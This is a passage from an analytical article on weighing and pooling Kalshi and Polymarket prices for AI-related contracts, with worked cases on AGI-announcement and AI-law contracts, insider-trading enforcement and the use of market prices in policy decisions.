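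The hypothesis suggests that enthusiasm for a company or for AI in general should distort busy contracts less than thin ones. In Crane and Strumpf's data, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model predicted those races better, with a Brier score of 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that six days are too few to rule out bad luck. Still, many AI contracts are closer in trading volume to a House district contract than to Kalshi's two main presidential contracts, which drew $168 million.

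More trading doesn't reliably make prices more accurate, though. Clinton and Huang found that busier contracts were no more accurate than quiet ones of the same type. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) compared trading activity with calibration error in Polymarket's 1,000 deepest contracts and concluded that only a narrow set of them attract attention without providing information.

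### The platform that moves first

The platform whose price moves first, which traders sometimes treat as the better informed one, can change. In the 2024 election Polymarket usually moved first and Kalshi followed, but Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou found that this lead depended on which platform was more liquid at the time and on the direction of large trades. On an AI contract with more money on Kalshi, Kalshi could move first.

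Aktuğ and Torul used a method from stock market research that treats the prices on their nine platforms as imperfect copies of one common price, and estimated how much of that price's movement starts on each platform. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85 percent of the movement, and no bookmaker for more than 11 percent. Polymarket led in prices compared every five minutes, and Betfair in prices compared hourly. Kalshi had a noticeable share within 32 days of opening its contract, but they couldn't statistically distinguish it from less informative platforms.

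Aktuğ and Torul attribute Polymarket's speed to a formula that reprices the contract after each trade. This is doubtful, because Polymarket had already replaced that formula with an order book, a change that navnoorbawa dates to 2023 in *The Math of Prediction Markets*. Polymarket's price also changed in only about 1 percent of the five-minute intervals in Aktuğ and Torul's data, so their finding at that interval rests on few price changes.

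These methods measure which platform moved first, not which was right. They derive the common price from the platforms' own prices, without using the election result. If one person pushes a price up for a bad reason and traders elsewhere copy it, the methods still credit the first platform with leading.

In October 2024, a French trader known as Théo built a position of more than $30 million on Trump across several Polymarket accounts, at one point holding over 20 percent of the YES shares. The economist Rajiv Sethi first suspected manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive were known. Polymarket's price for Trump was on average 2.4 points above Kalshi's that month, and Crane and Strumpf don't try to estimate how much of that was due to Théo. Théo turned out to be right, but a Kalshi trader who bought because Polymarket's price was higher was partly relying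 on one man's opinion.

The leader can also overshoot. After the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Trump, Polymarket's price for Trump rose 11 points and then fell back to 2 points above where it had started, all within four hours, according to Nechepurenko's figures. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by the same amount and stayed up. Clinton and Huang found reversals from one day to the next in 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential contracts.

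Knowing which platform moved first is most useful for spotting an outdated price. If one platform has reacted to an hour-old announcement and the other hasn't had a trade since, the price on the platform that reacted deserves more weight. Once both have traded for a day or two after the news, which one moved first is no longer a reason to prefer either.

### When some traders already know

Dozens or hundreds of employees may know when their company will release an AI model, whereas nobody knew in advance who would win the November 2024 election. If some of these employees trade, the price on their platform moves towards the truth before any announcement, making that platform the better source for that contract.

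There is evidence that insiders trade on prediction markets. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had used confidential company information on prediction markets including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report in which a spokesperson said that company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

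Wired also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a summary of that report, lists account age, trading history and investment size among the criteria. These criteria justify suspicion but don't prove insider trading, because a new account that makes one large bet might belong to someone who is merely confident.

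The largest published case involves Google, though not its AI models. In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer since 2014, with fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on search trends, and prosecutors allege that he had access to unpublished data for Google's annual list of popular searches. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland, and Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) interprets the case as a sign that American authorities believe they can pursue such trading anywhere in the world.

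In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued an advisory asserting its power to prosecute people who misuse confidential information on prediction markets, and it brought its first insider case in April, according to Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026). The Information reported that companies were already trying to stop employees from betting on what they knew.

The platforms' position is more awkward. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that both Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information because their trades act as a "signal". By August 2026, Kalshi was keen to prove that it polices such trades, according to Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026).

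Kalshi can police trading more easily because its customers trade under their own names, while *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* notes that Polymarket allows pseudonyms. An employee who wants to hide would therefore probably choose Polymarket, and both the OpenAI and the Google cases involved it. So a sudden move in a Polymarket release contract, with no news and no reaction on Kalshi, deserves more attention than the same move in a contract on a law.

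How much more weight to give a price that has jumped on one platform depends on how often such jumps come from insiders. Suppose a contract on a model's release this month jumps from 20 to 60 cents on Polymarket while Kalshi stays near 20. Assume the model appears 95 percent of the time when the jump comes from an insider, and that other jumps mean nothing, which leaves the chance at 20 percent. If half of such jumps come from insiders, the chance of a release is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20, or 57.5 percent. If only one in five does, the chance is 35 percent. The accounts flagged by Unusual Whales can't be used to estimate the right fraction, because it chose them for looking suspicious. The jump could also be an attempt to move the price, which costs little in a thinly traded contract.

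There is some evidence of informed trading on Kalshi as well. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) used 41.6 million trades to measure how far informed buying and selling moves prices, and found a larger effect in "single-name" contracts than in broad-based ones. Spreads on single-name contracts were only modestly wider, even though people who post offers there run a greater risk of trading with someone who knows more. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to other traders buying too many YES shares in contracts that mostly end in NO, which brings in enough profit to cover the losses to insiders. That is a further reason to suspect that a low YES price on one company's product is too high when nobody seems to have inside information.

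Inside knowledge also has limits. OpenAI employees may know a release date a few weeks ahead, but not which company will lead a ranking in a year or what Congress will pass. Employees can also influence some outcomes. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, treat "corruption-prone" contracts as a concern alongside insider trading and manipulation. A release contract looks like one, since someone who has bet on a delay may be able to cause it.

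If enforcement works, prices will become fairer to ordinary traders but less informative just before launches. A platform's prices may then be less informative in 2027 than its record of early, accurate moves in 2024 or 2025 suggests.

### Markets and other forecasters

No platform has a clear lead over another, and election evidence is mixed on whether markets as a group deserve more weight than people who don't trade. In 2024, every market beat every poll-based model in the national race. In the 2022 midterms, prediction markets did worse than expert forecasters, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

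Outside politics, the results are also mixed. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that markets forecast company earnings better than professional analysts. In mid-2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared market prices with specialists' estimates. Polymarket gave a 34 percent chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, Kalshi gave 32 percent, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28 percent. The platforms were closer to each other than to Hausfather's projection, so their agreement didn't prove that either was right.

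Market prices matched expert judgment less well on subjects with less data. After an outbreak on a cruise ship, Polymarket traders gave a 19 percent chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026, and the price later fell to 5 percent. An infectious-disease researcher called the true risk "very, very low". Traders also gave a 16 percent chance that a quantum computer would derive a Bitcoin user's private key by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the dates implied by the market were probably too early.

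Who makes the forecasts may matter more than whether they trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared markets with polls that combine forecasters' stated probabilities, using both small groups of proven forecasters and larger, ordinary crowds. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, but the small groups did better than the larger crowds. This is a reason to take Metaculus seriously even though no money is at stake there.

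However, proven forecasters have done poorly on AI questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent, and specialists put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

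The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern on a larger scale when he scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

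Traders on all the platforms read the same forecasts, so their prices can be wrong in the same direction. If Kalshi and Polymarket are both too low on a question about what AI will be able to do, no weighting of the two will fix it. A reader should then be more willing to believe the higher price, or the estimate of specialists who work on the systems. This doesn't apply to contracts on laws, stock-market debuts or which company leads a ranking, because faster AI progress doesn't favour either side. It also doesn't justify adding a fixed number of points to the price, since forecasters may have already noticed and corrected their mistake.

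### A default order for AI contracts

The rankings by Clinton and Huang and by Crane and Strumpf are based on political contracts, so neither covers the platforms' track records on AI. Without those records, a reader can compare two prices by the following criteria, most important first.

1. The contract whose rules come closer to the reader's own question gets more weight, even if it is on the less accurate platform. An error in the event can be worth 20 points, while the platforms' records differ by far less.
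2. A price with a narrow spread and real depth beats one without them. Total volume is a poor substitute.
3. For contracts that pay within a year or so, a platform where people can stake large sums of real money beats one with a low limit or play money. For events several years away the order can reverse, because locked-up money distorts a market price and does nothing to a forecast on Metaculus.
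4. A record counts if it covers the same kind of question, with Brier scores on the same contracts and the same days. Fewer than a few hundred independent contracts say little about platforms only a few points apart.
5. Having moved first counts in the hours after news, and in contracts on something that a company's staff may already know.

The overall accuracy percentage that a platform quotes in its marketing rarely deserves any weight, because it mostly reflects which contracts the platform lists.

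Kalshi and Polymarket will often be similar on the first three criteria, and equal weights are then the sensible default. Their scores across the 56 state and district contests of 2024 differed by 0.001. Even if equal weights are wrong, the error is usually small. With prices of 40 and 48 percent, putting 70 percent of the weight on the higher price raises the estimate from 44 to 45.6 percent, a change smaller than the spread on many AI contracts.

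## A worked case: contracts on an AGI announcement

Three contracts on an AGI announcement expire on 31 December 2026. Polymarket has one on OpenAI, and Kalshi has one on OpenAI and another on any company. In spring 2026 their prices ranged from 11 to 17 cents. The average, about 14 cents, is a poor estimate of the chance of AGI this year because the contracts pay out on an announcement rather than on AGI itself, one price comes from an outdated trade, and the quotes were taken weeks apart.

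### What has to happen

Polymarket's contract pays YES if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the deadline. Official information from OpenAI is the primary source for deciding the outcome, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives the full rule on ClearMarket, a site that copies rules and prices from both platforms.

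Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, reproduces the rule and its only source line, "Outcome verified from OpenAI", so press reports have no formal role in settling the contract.

The two events are nearly the same, and neither rule defines AGI. The contracts differ in what evidence counts and who judges it. Kalshi's staff judge it on Kalshi, and UMA's token holders judge it on Polymarket if there is a dispute. ClearMarket gives Polymarket's rule a C for clarity because the rule allows several sources and doesn't say how to choose between them. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* labels the same contract "low risk". Automated labels like these can't replace reading the rule.

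Kalshi's third contract covers an announcement by any company, including OpenAI, so the OpenAI contracts are subset contracts and should never cost more than it does.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

A hard case for these rules came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the press briefing from the news site The New Stack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

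A YES holder could argue that a company's president is an official representative and that his meaning was plain. A NO holder could answer that the president had a direct chance to declare AGI and didn't. Press reports don't settle the matter. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman said Astra qualifies as AGI, while *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports executives saying only that this could mark the moment.

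Polymarket's voters could therefore find some support for YES in the headlines, while Kalshi's staff would have to look at OpenAI's own words. It isn't clear whether either platform paid YES holders because of the briefing. Kalshi could also pay the last traded price, as it did in its market on Cardi B's halftime appearance.

A reader could have allowed for this in advance. Suppose there was an 8 percent chance that OpenAI would say something this ambiguous before the deadline, and a 25 percent chance that the platforms would then decide differently. The contracts would pay differently 2 percent of the time. That would explain a price gap of at most 2 points.

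The any-company contract is open to even more argument. Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Astra is another company's product, so whether his post counts depends on whether the rule requires a company to announce its own achievement.

Huang had made a looser claim before. Keegan reports in *Jensen Huang* that Lex Fridman asked Huang on his podcast about an AI able to start, grow and run a successful technology company, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." "We" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity. Huang then hedged, saying Fridman had been talking about a company worth $1 billion. The more companies a contract covers, the more often someone will have to rule on whether remarks like this count as an announcement.

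All three contracts are about what a company chooses to announce. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. If so, ending the contractual trigger made an announcement more likely without making any model more capable.

### Which of the prices were real

The table lists the prices in order of date. The any-company quote has no date.

| Date | Contract | Price in cents |
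|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenAI, both platforms | 11 to 15 |
| 3 April 2026 or earlier | OpenAI, Kalshi | 15 |
| Late April | OpenAI, Polymarket | 16 |
| May | OpenAI, Polymarket | 14 |
| 3 June | OpenAI, Polymarket | 12 |
| Undated | Any company, Kalshi | Last trade 17, bid 13, ask 14 |

The last trade, at 17 cents, was stale because shares were on offer at 14. The midpoint between the bid and the ask was 13.5 cents. Comparing the last trade with Polymarket's 12 cents would have suggested that companies other than OpenAI added 5 points to the chance of an announcement, but the midpoint implied only 1.5.

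At 13.5 cents, the any-company contract also cost less than Kalshi's own OpenAI contract at 15. It should cost at least as much, because it also pays if OpenAI makes the announcement. If both quotes held at the same moment, a trader could buy YES on any company for 14 cents and NO on OpenAI for 85. The pair costs 99 cents and always pays at least $1, but Kalshi's fees add about 1.7 cents, so the trade loses money unless another company makes the announcement. A mispricing of a cent or two can therefore persist, but here the quotes more likely came from different days.

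Little money backed any of these prices. Orrery's page from May shows $10 traded on Polymarket's contract in 24 hours and $9,100 in liquidity. By 3 June the contract had drawn $78,330 in total.

Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists trades over three days in May. Of the 50 entries, 44 were for less than $50. All 50 total about $3,700, and one account's two purchases of NO shares, worth about $2,770, make up three quarters of that. The YES price fell from 15 cents to about 12 at around the same time. So the 12-cent price largely reflects one trader's decision to bet against an announcement and another's willingness to take most of the other side by buying YES in matching amounts.

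The spread was narrow, at least for tiny orders. One trader bought 15 YES shares at 12 cents and soon sold them at 11. Including fees, the trader paid $1.88 and got back $1.61, a loss of about 14%. At prices this low, even a one-cent spread can take a noticeable part of the stake.

### Quotes from different days

The OpenAI contracts were priced at 15 percent on Kalshi and 12 percent on Polymarket, but the Kalshi price dates from 3 April at the latest and the Polymarket price from 3 June. A contract with a fixed deadline should lose value as time passes without the event, because fewer days remain for it to happen.

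If the chance of an announcement is the same every day, a probability p with T days to go should shrink, once only t days remain, to

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

There were 272 days left on 3 April and 211 on 3 June. Adjusted for the shorter period, Kalshi's 15 percent becomes 1 − 0.85^(211/272), or about 12 percent, which is Polymarket's price.

The assumption is crude, since announcements cluster around product launches, but it fits Kalshi's prices for later deadlines. Solflare lists 26 percent for an announcement before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030. Those figures imply about a 13 percent chance in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, if no announcement has come before that year. The 15 percent for the last nine months of 2026 implies a somewhat faster pace.

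Polymarket's price closest in date to Kalshi's 15 was 16, in late April, so the two platforms' prices may never have differed much.

With seven months to go, the return traders want on locked-up money affects the price only a little. For a trader who wants 4 percent a year, a price of 12 cents on 3 June is consistent with any estimated probability from 10 to 12.3 percent. The price needs no correction for the value of the dollar a winning contract pays, because a press release hardly changes what a dollar buys.

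Neither platform has a measured record on AI contracts, so the default is to weight them equally. A reader who had not adjusted for time might instead give Polymarket two thirds of the weight, because its quote was newer.

### Pooling what is left

A plain average would do for prices as close as these. When prices are further apart, a common method is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the pooled log-odds are

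w₁ × ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ × ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

To turn the result L back into a probability, compute 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Prices of 10 and 20 percent have log-odds of −2.20 and −1.39. With equal weights, these average −1.79, which corresponds to 14.3 percent. Taking the square root of the product of the odds, 1/9 and 1/4, gives the same answer, pooled odds of 1/6. Putting three quarters of the weight on the 10 percent price gives 12 percent, and putting it on the 20 percent price gives 17 percent. The choice of weights matters more here than the choice between this method and a plain average, which gives 15 percent.

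The main argument for pooling in log-odds is that it makes no difference whether news comes before or after pooling. Suppose some news doubles the odds on both platforms, to 2 to 9 and 2 to 4. Pooling those gives 1 to 3, or 25 percent, and so does doubling the earlier pooled odds of 1 to 6. A plain average of the prices lacks this property.

The argument against averaging log-odds assumes that one platform is exactly right, the other is worthless, and the reader has no idea which is which. In that case, the correct probability is the plain average of the two prices. Averaging log-odds suits a case where both groups of traders know something, which seems closer to the truth for two real-money platforms.

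Log-odds pooling is also very sensitive to prices near zero. Pooling 1 percent with 20 percent gives 4.8 percent, while pooling 3 percent with 20 percent gives 8.1 percent. A two-cent difference on a long shot can easily come from fees or locked-up money, so a plain average is safer for prices below about 5 cents.

Some forecasters push a pooled figure further from 50 percent, reasoning that separate groups have different information. There is little reason to do that here, because traders on both platforms follow the same company and can see each other's prices.

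For the OpenAI contracts in early June, the Polymarket price and the time-adjusted Kalshi price were both about 12 percent, so pooling them gives about 12 percent whatever the weights. Using Kalshi's unadjusted price of 15 percent instead gives 13.4 percent with equal weights and 12.9 percent with two thirds of the weight on Polymarket.

The any-company contract shouldn't go into the pool, because it pays on a broader event. Its 14-cent ask is better used as an upper limit on OpenAI's chance, though only a rough one because the quote is undated.

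The bottom of the range comes from the bid, which the May trades suggest was 11 cents. After the correction for locked-up money, that bid is consistent with a belief as low as 9 percent. A fair statement for early June 2026 would have been "9 to 14 percent, most likely about 12, that OpenAI announces AGI by the end of the year". Shortening that to a 12 percent chance of AGI would be a mistake.

These odds are out of date. If the contracts are still trading in December 2026, their prices mostly measure how traders expect each platform to treat Brockman's remarks. The platforms may well treat them differently, in which case pooling the OpenAI prices would also be wrong.

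### A federal AI law on two platforms

Polymarket and Kalshi also had contracts on American AI legislation in 2026, with nearly the same deadline. On 3 June, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed Kalshi's contract at 17 percent, and its *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* listed Polymarket's at 9 percent. Both figures come from the same minute, so timing can't explain the gap, but the contracts' rules differ.

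| What the law does | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Bans creating certain AI | Products using large language models | Any AI system, and also bans on release |
| Limits training or uses | Products using large language models | Any AI system |
| Restricts foreign sales or the use of foreign models | Counts | Not listed |
| Requires human oversight | Not listed | Counts |
| Takes effect without the president's signature | Counts | Doesn't count |

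These contracts overlap only partly. A law requiring a person to approve certain automated decisions could pay only on Polymarket, and one restricting foreign sales of American language models could pay only on Kalshi. ClearMarket gives Kalshi's rule an A for clarity and Polymarket's a B, but a clear rule can still cover a different event from the one a reader cares about.

Averaging the log-odds gives 12.5 percent, which isn't the probability of any particular law. If both prices are accurate, there is at most a 9 percent chance that a law satisfies both contracts, and a 17 to 26 percent chance that a law satisfies at least one. A company that would have to add human oversight to its product needs the Polymarket price, while one that sells a language model abroad needs Kalshi's.

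The rules alone could explain the 8-point gap only if there were at least an 8 percent chance of a law that pays out only on Kalshi. That is almost half of Kalshi's price, and it seems too high for a narrow set of trade restrictions and unsigned bills. Thin trading is more likely to explain most of the gap. Kalshi's contract had drawn $7,123 in total, with $31 in the previous day, so its 17 percent price may have been out of date.

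Polymarket's contract had drawn $99,437, but its price was hardly more reliable. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows it at 30 cents in May, with nothing traded in 24 hours and $1,900 in liquidity. Orrery also recorded a one-day fall of 7 points, to 23 cents, on $151.51 of volume. By 3 June the price was 9 cents. If Kalshi's price was near 17 cents throughout, Polymarket's went from 13 points above it to 8 points below within about a month.

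The gap was also worth less to arbitrageurs than it seemed. Buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have cost 92 cents at the displayed prices, or a little over 93 with fees, and returned about 13 percent a year if the rules matched. But if a law had resolved the contract YES only on Kalshi, the trader would have lost the whole stake, and so few contracts were on offer that no one could have earned more than a few dollars.

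The June prices are now out of date. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the midterms, though a few senators were still trying. Both contracts should end near zero unless a bill moves in the weeks between the election and the deadline, and a reader in December will need new quotes for them too.

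## Using the prices in a policy decision

An official who has narrowed two platforms' prices to a range such as 10 to 14 percent may not need to narrow it further. That depends on how likely the event must be for action to be worthwhile.

### The probability at which acting pays

Suppose that acting costs C and prevents a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

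p > C / L.

For example, a federal agency would have to enforce an AI law if Congress passed one, and being unprepared would cost it $10 million in delays and lawsuits. Contracts on the law trade at 10 percent on one platform and 14 percent on another, and the gap remains after every check. If preparing costs $500,000, it is worthwhile when the law has more than a 5 percent chance of passing. Both prices are above that threshold, so the agency should prepare whichever platform is right. If preparing costs $1.2 million, the threshold is 12 percent, and the decision depends on which price is more accurate.

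Better evidence is then worth buying, up to a limit that the agency can calculate. If either price is equally likely to be right, the chance is 12 percent, and preparing and not preparing both cost $1.2 million on average. If a perfect adviser could tell the agency which price was right, it would prepare at 14 percent, for $1.2 million, and not prepare at 10 percent, with an expected loss of $1 million. The average would fall to $1.1 million, so the advice is worth at most $100,000, and advice from a fallible adviser is worth less. A small panel of forecasters might be worth paying for, but a long study would probably cost more than it saved.

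In general, the expected loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by L. When the threshold falls inside a narrow range, the decision is therefore hard, but the expected loss from getting it wrong is usually not very large.

The official's estimate of the loss is often rougher than the prices. If being unprepared could cost anywhere from $6 million to $24 million, the probability above which a $1.2 million preparation is worthwhile ranges from 20 percent down to 5 percent. If preparing prevents only half of the loss, that threshold doubles. Refining the loss estimate may therefore help the decision more than spending the same time on the price gap between platforms.

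Very large losses make the price almost irrelevant. A $10 million measure that would prevent a $100 billion disaster has a threshold of 0.01 percent, and no contract price can distinguish 0.01 percent from 1 percent, because fees and locked-up money affect the price by more than that difference. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They object that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. The formula allows this because anyone can push the threshold below any price by naming a larger L.

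They favor measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as technical expertise within government and the capacity to test AI systems. These measures have a lower threshold because some of the money is still well spent if the event never happens. If $800,000 of the agency's $1.2 million would pay for work it needed anyway, C is only $400,000 and the threshold falls from 12 percent to 4 percent. Prices of 10 and 14 percent are then both above the threshold, so the gap between them no longer affects the decision.

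The formula assumes that preparing doesn't change the chance of the event, and that the agency cares only about average cost. An agency that couldn't survive a $10 million loss would reasonably act at a lower probability, as people do when they buy insurance.

### Working rules for an office that uses prices

A memo that quotes a price should also give the platform, the event, the bid and ask, the date and the contract's resolution rules. An entry might begin "Polymarket, Anthropic debut valued at $1.75–2.00 trillion, bid 15 cents, ask 21, 4 November 2026", with the rules attached. If the memo only says "Markets give Anthropic an 18 percent chance", a reader a month later won't know what the chance refers to. Small changes of wording can also change a forecast substantially. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could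 do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report on exercises in 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI.

The price in the memo should be an average over several days, unless there has been important news. If a price jumps from 10 to 20 percent for one day and falls back, a seven-day average rises by only 1.4 points. This protects a decision from brief moves like the one on Polymarket after the Biden–Trump debate, which mostly disappeared within four hours. But if the price moves from 10 to 30 percent for a good reason and stays there, the seven-day average is only 16 percent after two days, so it is better to start a new average after clear news. Averaging does not remove a lasting gap between platforms or the effect of a patient manipulator.

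An office should never let the price of one thinly traded contract trigger an action automatically. If a programme released grants whenever a contract passed 20 percent, anyone who wanted a grant could buy shares to push the price up, and moving a typical technology contract by 10 points takes only about $16,000 of buying. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because thresholds are difficult to set in advance and people dispute what they mean once AI systems cross them. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests, but no single milestone has brought a dramatic change in policy.

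The review recommends triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or automation of more than half of AI research. A market price can also be a trigger. An office could agree to review its plans if the prices on both platforms stay above 20 percent for a week and people can trade at least $10,000 near the quoted prices. A review does little harm if the price turns out to be wrong, and a manipulator gains little by causing one.

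The office should log each use of a price, recording the contract, the range, the threshold, the decision and, later, the outcome. A few dozen entries can't show which platform is more accurate, but they can show how often a price changed a decision and how often a contract paid on something other than the event the office cared about. If prices never change a decision, the office can stop collecting them. Scoring also works for people's forecasts. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and Sarma and colleagues cite it as evidence that systematic scoring can identify people and methods that do much better than the baseline.

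A gap that has been 4 points for months and suddenly becomes 12 is worth investigating. The easiest things to check first are whether both quotes are from the same hour, whether one platform has clarified its rules, and whether only one group of traders has noticed some news. If none of these explains the change, an insider or a manipulator may have caused it. Close to a deadline, the traders may be disagreeing about the ruling rather than the event. Nechepurenko points out that where token holders settle disputes, the price includes a guess about how they will vote, which someone who reads the price as the event's probability will miss.

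Staff shouldn't bet on matters they decide. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Special Forces soldier who had bet on when Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. They allege that he used classified information about the mission to capture Maduro and won more than $400,000 on Polymarket. According to ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in October against such bets, including those based on unclassified but nonpublic information. The memo also says that "financial stakes can warp judgment", since an officer who has bet on the date of a strike has a financial interest in when it happens.

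Other institutions have set different limits. Minnesota has banned state employees from trading on nonpublic information (Dawson, 2026, *Minnesota bans state employees from prediction markets insider trading*). The US Senate went further in April and barred its members and staff from trading on prediction markets at all. The House had not followed by May, when several proposals were before its committees (Roll Call, 2026, *Prediction markets put under spotlight by House oversight panel*).

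The Senate's rule is the better model for an office that makes AI policy. It is hard to prove what information an official traded on, and the conflict of interest exists even if the official knows nothing secret. A ban limited to contracts on the office's own subjects would probably be enough.

### Contracts that depend on a law passing

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20 percent chance of an event whether a particular action would change that chance. Conditional contracts seem to provide that information. For instance, a trader can bet on a serious AI incident next year if a safety law passes, and gets the money back if the law doesn't pass. The difference between that price and the price of the same bet if the law fails appears to measure the law's effect.

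A conditional price doesn't by itself show what effect a policy would have. *Conditional Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives an example using contracts on moving troops and on war. If a contract that pays only if both happen costs 6 cents and one that pays if the troops move costs 24 cents, the chance of war given the move is 6/24, or 25 percent. But the commander may have moved the troops because war was already coming, so the 25 percent doesn't show how much the move itself raises the risk of war.

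The same thing happens with the safety law. In the invented example below, a minor accident this spring might expose a fault in AI systems, making both the law and a serious incident more likely.

| | Minor accident | No minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law then passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious incident with the law | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of a serious incident without it | 50% | 5% |

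The law reduces the risk by a fifth in both columns. Passing it for certain would lower the overall chance of a serious incident from 14 percent to about 11. But the law passes in 24 percent of cases, and two thirds of those cases include a minor accident. The chance of a serious incident is therefore 28 percent if the law passes and 7 percent if it fails. Even perfectly accurate conditional prices would make the law appear to quadruple the risk it reduces.

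The blogger dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets produce conditional probabilities, which don't prove causation any more than correlations do. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares these markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and more likely to exercise, and randomised trials find a much smaller benefit, if any. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a 2016 election example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and the risk of a nuclear attack. The market price of an attack if Clinton wins is then a misleading guide to how her election would affect that risk.

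Hanson accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is small enough to manage. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he writes that it requires that new information may come out after traders set their prices, and that this information may influence the decision. If everybody already knew that the minor accident had happened, the two contracts in the example would trade at 40 and 50 cents, and the comparison would be correct. The main question is how often decision-makers act on something that traders didn't know when they set the price. A board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, Hanson's example in *Decision Selection Bias*, may know a good deal about the company that traders don't.

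Legislation seems a bad case for Hanson's side. A bill can take a year to reach a final vote, and the outcome depends on what happens in the meantime. The conditional prices become more useful as the vote approaches, and are most useful if the last few votes depend on something unrelated to AI, such as a dispute about spending.

Traders also have little reason to correct the prices of conditional contracts on unlikely laws. If a law has a 9 percent chance of passing, a trader who finds a 10-cent error in the contract that depends on it can expect to earn only 0.9 cents a share, after months of waiting.

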